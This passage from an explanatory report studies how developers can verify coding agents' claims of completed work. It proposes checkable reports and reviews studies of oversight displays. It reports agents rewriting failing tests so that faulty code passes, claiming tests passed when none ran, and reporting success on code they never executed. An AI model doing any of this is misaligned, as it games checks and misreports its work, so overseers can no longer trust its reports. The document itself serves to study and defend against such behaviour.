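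*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to undo. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Incidents and reversals are a better guide to how well review works than the number of reviews, because they are real consequences, but they include only faults that someone has noticed.

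### Agents that rewrite a failing test

Protecting tests matters because agents do change them. Zilberfeld (2026), in *AI Coding Agent Says the Test Was Wrong. Is It Right?*, describes agents that respond to a failure by declaring the test wrong and rewriting it. This happened seven times in one build. Zilberfeld, who teaches software testing, doesn't assume that the agent was mistaken each time. The code, the test, or both may be wrong, and the test may not even exercise the code. One of his tests was supposed to recreate a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two operations happen, but it never ran the race.

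Zilberfeld says only the test run gives a definite result, because the agent's reasons for blaming the test are hidden and it might reach a different conclusion on another day. But he admits he can't read everything the agent logs and usually checks only whether the tests pass, which he calls a bet rather than trust. He asked Claude to search the logs to trace the race-condition problem.

Suppose, in his example, that 700 of 1,000 first attempts by the shop's agent are correct, and the discriminating test fails on 240 of the 300 faulty ones. If the agent repairs the code in all 240 cases, 60 faulty attempts remain, or 6 per cent. If it repairs only half of them and rewrites the test for the rest, leaving the fault in place, 180 remain, or 18 per cent. Suppose it also corrects the test whenever the test wrongly fails on good code. All 1,000 reports then end with the tests passing in either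 case, but when the agent has rewritten tests to pass faulty code, the developer should make the comparison with the payment provider's list.

A hook that blocks all edits to test files would prevent good rewrites as well as bad ones. Zilberfeld's race-condition test, for example, needed changing. With the hook, someone other than the agent would have to decide whether a test is wrong, which would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

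### A running program and a failing build

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a group of colleagues who spent a week building an airline application with agents writing all the code (*Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?*, 2026). They estimated that they spent about two thirds of their time at the whiteboard and the rest on the tests, checks and instructions that guided the agents. They got about 80 per cent of the way to a finished application.

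The application ran, but the build (the automatic process that assembles and checks the software) was frequently "red", or failing. Laycock worries that people stop paying attention to a signal that is always red, and then miss the next real failure. Passing results also stop being reassuring. Parasuraman and Riley similarly describe people ignoring automation after false alarms, though here some of the alarms may have been justified. Laycock doesn't yet know why the build failed so often. Too many agents may have been working at once, or the parts of the system may have depended too much on each other.

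In her view, experienced developers are wary because building software doesn't guarantee that it will work in production. They want to know whether another team could take it over, how it will fail and whether anyone can change it next year. They can't learn this from a test run or a video made on the day the agent finishes. Nearly all the systems now in use were built by hand, and nobody has long experience with systems built by agents. In her article, she doesn't say how many developers feel this way, and the experiment deliberately pushed the method to its limits.

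### Evidence set against a bare claim

Several guides for developers contrast evidence with unsupported claims. *Verification before completion*, a set of instructions for agents, pairs a wrong example, in which an agent says the task is complete because another agent reported success, with a right one, in which it looks at the changed files, reruns the tests and gives the counts. Another pair shows that passing tests don't establish that the requirements are met, since an item-by-item check of the plan finds that the logout function is missing. *Review Proof Not Just Code* recommends asking for the smallest trustworthy evidence that the change works, so that a tiny fix doesn't come with a pile of recordings.

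Anthropic's *Best practices* adds that reviewing evidence is faster than repeating the check. That is probably true, but these guides use examples only to explain their advice. None includes data on how long each approach takes or on what users accepted with and without the evidence.

Anecdotes are better at showing that something can happen than how often it happens. One agent that edits a Showboat file is enough to prove that the document is not tamper-proof. But people tend to write about striking cases and tools they have built, and they can't report faults they never found, so their accounts don't establish rates. Success stories have the same limitation. Willison used to think it absurd to have one company's model review another's work, but now does it habitually because it has often found something. In one case, GPT-5.5 raised two problems in code written mostly by Claude, and a fresh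 Claude session confirmed both by running experiments. Willison doesn't say how many reviews found nothing or raised false alarms.

*Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) opens with a case in which anecdotes spread much faster than evidence. In late November 2026, many people came to believe that Claude was sabotaging machine-learning work, and one post of training curves drew 1.2 million views. Zafar then discusses Xinya Du's study of 855 Claude Code sessions, which kept the model and tasks the same and varied only what the agent was told its output would be used for. The study's grading interested Zafar more than its verdict, because it relied on an external test program and never on the agent's statement that its code worked.

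### Trust that passes through the checks

The developers in these accounts talk mostly about trusting tests, demonstrations and pipelines, and much less about trusting the AI. Scholl, Lammert and Betz (2026) call this "trust laundering". They interviewed 26 professional developers in six countries, with prepared questions and room for follow-ups. They analyzed the interviews using reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers develop common themes by interpreting the transcripts, and related the themes to established models of trust.

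The researchers report that developers place their trust in the means of checking the AI's work rather than in the AI itself. Developers first check whether the software works, then whether its structure is sound, and finally whether it follows the team's design principles. Some remained ambivalent about AI, which the researchers treat as a lasting state of trust rather than a stage on the way to a settled view.

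Interviews are good for learning how people explain their trust, but they don't establish how common the pattern is, whether the developers check as much as they say, or whether the checks justify their confidence. A developer who trusts a strong test suite written by colleagues has a good reason to accept work from an agent she doesn't trust, but that reason is much weaker if the agent wrote the suite.

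*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes how such trust extends through a chain of tools. In its example, Claude Code designs a program's structure, a developer approves the design, and GitHub's Copilot writes the code. The developer doesn't reread the design line by line, so when she relies on Copilot's code she is also relying on Claude Code. The paper calls trust that comes from repeated planning, testing and fixing "process trust", because it isn't trust in any single agent. At the shop, the same agent made the fix, chose the order for the test and wrote the report, and the second AI's approval was the only part of the process that came from elsewhere.

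## Designing a report that can be checked

A completion report is easier to judge if the user can see what the agent controlled, what the software recorded and what nobody checked. No known experiment has tested a report with all these features. Each feature is supported by studies of similar tools, by examples where its absence misled someone, or only by argument.

### Three reports on a date filter

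A charity keeps its donation records in a web application, and staff can export them as a spreadsheet. The file always contains all 9,000 donations since 2015, so the charity's developer asks a coding agent to let staff choose a start and an end date. The agent adds the two date fields to the export page and writes code to leave out donations outside those dates. But the software reads donations in batches of 500, and the agent's filter works only on the first batch, so any export still contains thousands of donations from the wrong dates.

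The agent could send only a claim: "Done. You can now choose dates when you export donations." If 70 per cent of its work on such tasks is correct, the claim raises the developer's confidence to about 73 per cent, using the same illustrative figures as for the shop. To learn more, he would have to start the new version, export a month of donations and sort the spreadsheet by date, which might take 15 minutes. If a missed fault would take up 120 minutes later, checking saves time on average whenever the chance of a fault is above 12.5 per cent. Here the chance is about 27 per cent, so he should check.

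The agent could instead add "161 tests passed" to its report. If the tests ran on the final code, the developer can conclude that some older features probably still work, but he can't tell whether any test used a date. Reading the tests to find out might take 10 minutes, and he might still need the 15-minute trial afterwards. If the count leads him to estimate the chance of a fault at only 8 per cent, he will skip the trial and miss the fault.

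A checkable report on the same code could look like this:

| Part of the report | Content | One-click action |
|---|---|---|
| Not checked | An export of the charity's real donations. The test used 6 invented ones. | Export a copy of the real data |
| Not done | The weekly export by email still includes every date. | None |
| Result | With the dates set to 1 and 31 March, the file contained the 4 donations from March and left out the other 2. | Rerun, or change the dates |
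| Test history | The agent wrote the test after the code. It failed on the old code, which exported all 6 donations, and on a copy whose filter deliberately left out the last day. | Open the test and its output |
| Older tests | 160 passed, none failed, and 7 did not run because there was no email server. The agent altered none of them. | See the 7 tests |
| Version | All results come from the version in the pull request. | Compare versions |

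The developer can conclude that the filter works on a small export and that the test would have caught at least two mistakes. On the earlier figures, a discriminating test would lower the chance of a fault to about 8 per cent, but this one used six invented donations, which is a reason for more doubt. Exporting a copy of the real data takes one click and perhaps two minutes, so the check is worth making if the chance of a fault is above 2 per cent. He exports the copy, sees donations from 2015 in a file that should cover one month, and sends the work back.

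The agent could not have listed the batches as unchecked because it had overlooked them. But someone who knew that the charity had 9,000 donations could have noticed the gap from the size of the test. The saving requires the toolmaker to keep a running copy of the program and its data ready for that click.

### Commands, results and versions

Yang and colleagues propose that each claim of success should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. Naming the version matters because an agent may deliver code it never ran. When Wang and colleagues had coding agents build other agents in *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required reports for both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Software can detect such a mismatch by comparing files, without judging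 the code. Gao applies this rule strictly and counts a repair as complete only if the latest run of each of the two named checks passed on exactly the final code.

The software should also capture the results itself, because agents sometimes misreport them. *VISTA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build web applications from visual designs, found that in 8.3 per cent of runs a check failed and the agent then claimed it had passed. In one run, a script stopped early because a download program was missing, yet the agent reported that the login and page checks had succeeded.

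Agents' messages also leave out most of the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,115 sessions with a final report and a log. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The average report referred to 9.4 per cent of its session's actions. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them. A simple program can find some cases like this. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares final messages with command logs and counts runs in which the agent claims that tests passed but ran none.

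Connecting every sentence in a report to the right action is harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking claims about outcomes that no action in the log verified. But when 99 claims were judged against the logs, a language model found support for 67 per cent, while a person found support for 36 per cent. A tool that relied on such a model would mark far too many claims as "verified". A safer tool would attach each result when the command runs, and visibly leave other claims without a link.

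A single verdict can also hide checks that never happened. If the charity's seven email tests counted as passes, the developer would wrongly believe the software still sends email correctly. If they counted as failures, he might reject good work because of a missing server. Gao therefore records a check as "unknown" when an error stops it before it reaches the code under test, and showing this third outcome takes almost no extra effort.

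There is a strong case that capturing results and versions makes the report more accurate, because it removes known errors. No one has yet tested whether this helps users make better decisions.

### The history of each test

In Xu and Wu's replays, nearly half of the comparable passes could not have exposed the bug, which is a reason for a report to show whether each test failed before the change. The reason for the failure matters too. Pandey's *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard* describes a workflow at the software company Salesforce in which the system confirms that new tests fail for the expected reason before the agent writes the code. A table then links each requirement to its code and tests, so that a requirement without a test is easy to spot.

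The charity's report also includes a deliberate mistake, because even a test that only checked for the new filter's date boxes would fail on the old code.

The evidence for naming the test's author is weaker. Konstantinou and colleagues found that tests written by models detect fewer faults when the model has already seen the code, but the tests missed most of the selected faults either way. A label may also have little effect on readers, since reviewers in two experiments judged code much the same whether or not they were told that an AI had written it. If the report shows the expected result next to the label, readers can judge that result themselves. The charity's treasurer can say whether a donation made on 31 March belongs in a March export, no matter who wrote the test.

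Reporting changes to existing tests is useful because a user who doesn't know that the agent rewrote a failing test will misread the pass. Software can detect these changes by comparing files. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) calls one version of this error "maintenance overreliance", in which engineers assume that an updated test still checks what it was meant to check. The paper lists twelve such errors but has no data on how common they are.

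### What the agent left undone

It seems that users can usually believe an agent that says its work is incomplete. In one part of *AgentSWE*, Wang and colleagues found nine reports with unsupported claims, all of which said the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though these numbers are small.

Yang and colleagues show how an honest report could have described the plugin that passed a start-up test with a mock and then hung. It would include the 19-millisecond result, a note that the test used a mock, and the sentence "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user wanted to run the plugin in OpenCode. This wording keeps the real result and shows the user what to try next.

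An agent can also be too cautious. In another case, an agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only done the preparation. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide six finished changes. Yang and colleagues suggest testing whether a reporting method encourages excessive caution by scoring an overstated, an accurate and an over-hedged report of the same work.

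An agent's list of gaps will also be incomplete. When agents in Smyth and colleagues' study left a review incomplete, they reported it only a fifth of the time, and no agent can list a risk it hasn't detected. So the software should record the conditions of each check, such as the use of the six invented donations, whether or not the agent lists them as a limitation.

### Inspecting evidence instead of all the code

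Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which a developer looks for justification instead of reading everything. The developer would ask whether the work fits the requirements, whether the agent had good reasons for its main decisions, and whether it disclosed its assumptions and uncertainty. Aleti and colleagues also distinguish trust from trustworthiness, the properties of a system that justify relying on it.

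Whoever selects the evidence can leave out the part that would change the user's mind. Aleti and colleagues write that trustworthiness also depends on what a system "chooses to reveal", which seems risky if the agent makes that choice. Reading code can uncover problems that nobody thought to ask about, such as an export page that works without a password. A reasonable compromise is for the software to collect the same basic evidence on every task and keep the full code and record one click away. Someone should still read the code for sensitive changes, such as those to payments or access rights.

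Even selected evidence may go unread. Six of the ten practitioners interviewed for *Waypoint* skimmed agents' plans, limited their reading time or went through the review quickly. One would read at most a page, and another had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". These readers would probably miss an important gap at the bottom of a long report.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends starting with the claims whose failure would matter most and asking what could disprove each one. For code that retries a failed operation, a reviewer might want to know whether the retries ever stop and whether they could charge a customer twice. A test that simulates repeated failures could answer those questions, while an explanation of the code doesn't.

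The report could order its items by simple rules instead of the agent's own ranking of risks, since an agent that overlooked a risk will also rank it badly. Unchecked conditions could come first, followed by changes to data or permissions, and then claims with no recorded result. Ordering items this way is sensible because users have limited attention, but nobody has compared different orders to see which helps users catch more faults.

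### When a tidy display only reassures

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested a display that resembles the checkable report in several ways. Their agent used websites to answer questions. The display listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements of each question. It marked each requirement with a tick, question mark or cross and linked it to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve employees of a technology company each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary step-by-step record. Half the answers were wrong.

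The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The display did not help people catch more errors, but it made them more confident about the errors they missed. The time saving may be due to chance, since the confidence interval is consistent with no difference. There were also only two fewer wrongful rejections, which is too small a difference to establish an effect.

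The ticks came from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly believed it had met still got a green tick. A tick based on a recorded test result might mislead people less, although the shop's code would still have got one despite its midnight fault. The charity's report therefore gives the actual result, with the dates and the number of donations, instead of a tick. A reader can compare those details with what she knows, which she couldn't do with a tick alone.

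### One action to rerun a check

The best evidence for one-click checks comes from HANSEL, which let people interact with the pages a web agent had used and made checking quicker. Zhang and colleagues found that participants opened the evidence pages in all 56 trials with HANSEL, and in 54 of them immediately after reading the answer. Participants rated direct use of the pages 4.64 out of 5 and the step-by-step record 3.36. People may therefore be more likely to read evidence they can interact with, at least when researchers are watching.

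But HANSEL did not detectably improve accuracy. If the charity's developer had rerun the test with the same six donations, it would have passed again. Changing the dates or the data would be more useful, and the report should make that as easy as repeating the test. In a position paper, Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews and interactive summaries for people who don't program. The treasurer, for example, could open the exported spreadsheet without knowing how to run a test.

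### Questions for the agent and questions for people

Tests can't settle what the charity means by "date". A donor may promise money on 30 March and pay on 2 April, and someone has to decide which date the export should use. Pandey distinguishes judgments like this from lookups, which can be answered from the code, documentation, tests or version history. Whether the software reads donations in batches is a lookup, so the charity's agent should have checked it.

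Salesforce adopted this division after the first version of its workflow sent nearly every open question to an engineer, including which naming convention applied and which command ran the tests. In the revised workflow, agents have to answer such questions themselves and cite what they found.

Pandey describes a feature that let users disconnect part of a mobile app from its data source. The agents learned from the code how the app stored such connections and how its undo function worked. People had to decide only whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed text in it. The team chose to clear everything, which contradicted an assumption in the draft specification, so the workflow updated the requirements and tests before continuing. A second piece of work needed no human decision.

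This is a company's account of two successes, and it doesn't give figures for faults or for how often agents tried to look up an answer that required judgment. An agent that finds one use of the payment date in the charity's code may conclude that the question is settled. The report should therefore list each assumption that affects the result, along with its source, so the treasurer can object.

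Salesforce's workflow also lets its final AI judge turn a pass into a failure, but never a failure into a pass. This stops a persuasive argument from replacing missing evidence, but each added gate can also reject correct work. If three gates each wrongly reject 5 per cent of correct work, and their errors are unrelated, together they reject about 14 per cent. A broken verifier can reject far more, as in Sion and April's study, where one blocked 14 of 15 correct programs.

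When a gate fails, the report should therefore explain why, and a named person should be able to overrule the gate. Jarmak recommends that each exception record who allowed it, why, what evidence was available and what needs to happen afterwards. The override keeps a faulty test from blocking good work indefinitely, and the records can show whether people have started to bypass the gate by habit.

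### Agreeing on the checks before the work starts

A user can also demand evidence before the agent writes any code. *Waypoint* describes a code editor extension, also called Waypoint, in which a developer reviews and approves an agent's plan. The plan lists the main decisions and the assumptions, with evidence for each assumption. Each phase of the plan ends with acceptance criteria. Some criteria name a command and its expected result. Others need a person's judgment, so the agent may not mark those as complete. The developer can comment on any part of the plan, reject an assumption or add a criterion.

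Sixteen people, most of them working developers, each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager they did not know. They used Waypoint for one and the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex for the other, with the order balanced across participants. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time reviewing and revising the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
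| Requests for tests, criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Participants' accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Mean number of tests the agent added | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Mean time to carry out the plan | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

Participants asked for more evidence with Waypoint than with the built-in modes, and the agents followed more of their requests. In the built-in modes, agents did not follow seven requests, six of which concerned planned tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. Participants made different requests in the two conditions, which may explain part of the gap.

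Participants also reported more trust with Waypoint (3.81 against 3.25 out of 5), but it's unclear whether they had good reason to trust it more. They did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan. All 32 finished programs passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 that agents built without any plan. The tests were incomplete, since one program from the built-in mode passed even though it lacked the planned web and mobile changes. Participants saw neither the finished code nor the 161 records of evidence that Waypoint's agents attached to completed criteria, so the study can't show whether such records help people catch faults.

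The comparison is also between two whole workflows, so any one of Waypoint's features may account for the differences. Most participants would use Waypoint for large or risky changes, and one preferred the faster built-in mode for small fixes. For the charity's filter, a single criterion agreed in advance might have been enough: "An export of last year's real donations contains no other dates." The agent would have had to run that export and would have found the fault before writing its report.

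### Measuring whether a display works

A toolmaker could test whether a report helps by randomly giving users different displays of the same finished work, some of which has known faults. Enoiu recommends using software versions with faults that occurred naturally, because artificial faults may be unusually easy or hard to see. He also suggests counting how often people accept false claims, inspect the evidence and overrule the agent. The main results would be the catch rate, the over-rejection rate and the time people spend checking.

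These results can conflict, so the toolmaker also has to weigh them against each other. In this invented example, a missed fault wastes 120 minutes and a wrongful rejection wastes 60.

| | Green test count | Checkable report |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% |
| Over-rejection rate | 10% | 12% |
| Mean checking time | 6 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total cost per 100 changes, 20 of them faulty | 2,520 minutes | 2,196 minutes |
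| Total cost per 100 changes, 5 of them faulty | 1,530 minutes | 1,764 minutes |

The checkable report saves time if a fifth of the agent's work is faulty, but takes more time than it saves if only a twentieth is. Experiments usually need a high share of faults to produce enough data, so the toolmaker should recalculate the net time saved using the share that users face in practice. That figure may still overstate the benefit, because people who rarely encounter faults probably check less carefully.

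The faults should include some that the evidence reveals and some that it doesn't. The charity's developer could find the batch fault by following up the six invented donations. If the export page had also worked without a password, nothing in the report would have pointed to it. A display that helps people catch the first kind of fault might also make them feel safe enough to miss more of the second, and a single catch rate for both kinds could hide this.

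The experiment would also need roughly 95 judgments of faulty work for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40 to 60 per cent. It would need more if each person makes several judgments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24 for each display, and the HANSEL experiment had 28.

Satisfaction and acceptance are much easier to measure, but relying on them can lead toolmakers to choose the wrong design. Jarmak cites an experiment with 199 people in which making them think before they accepted an AI's answer reduced overreliance, although participants liked the most effective versions least. A toolmaker who relied on satisfaction scores would probably remove those versions. Jarmak recommends measuring the faults people detect together with delays, bypasses and workarounds, since a check doesn't help if everyone avoids it.

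Counting clicks on the evidence has a similar weakness. It can show that the charity's developer opened the test, but not whether he noticed that it used only six donations.
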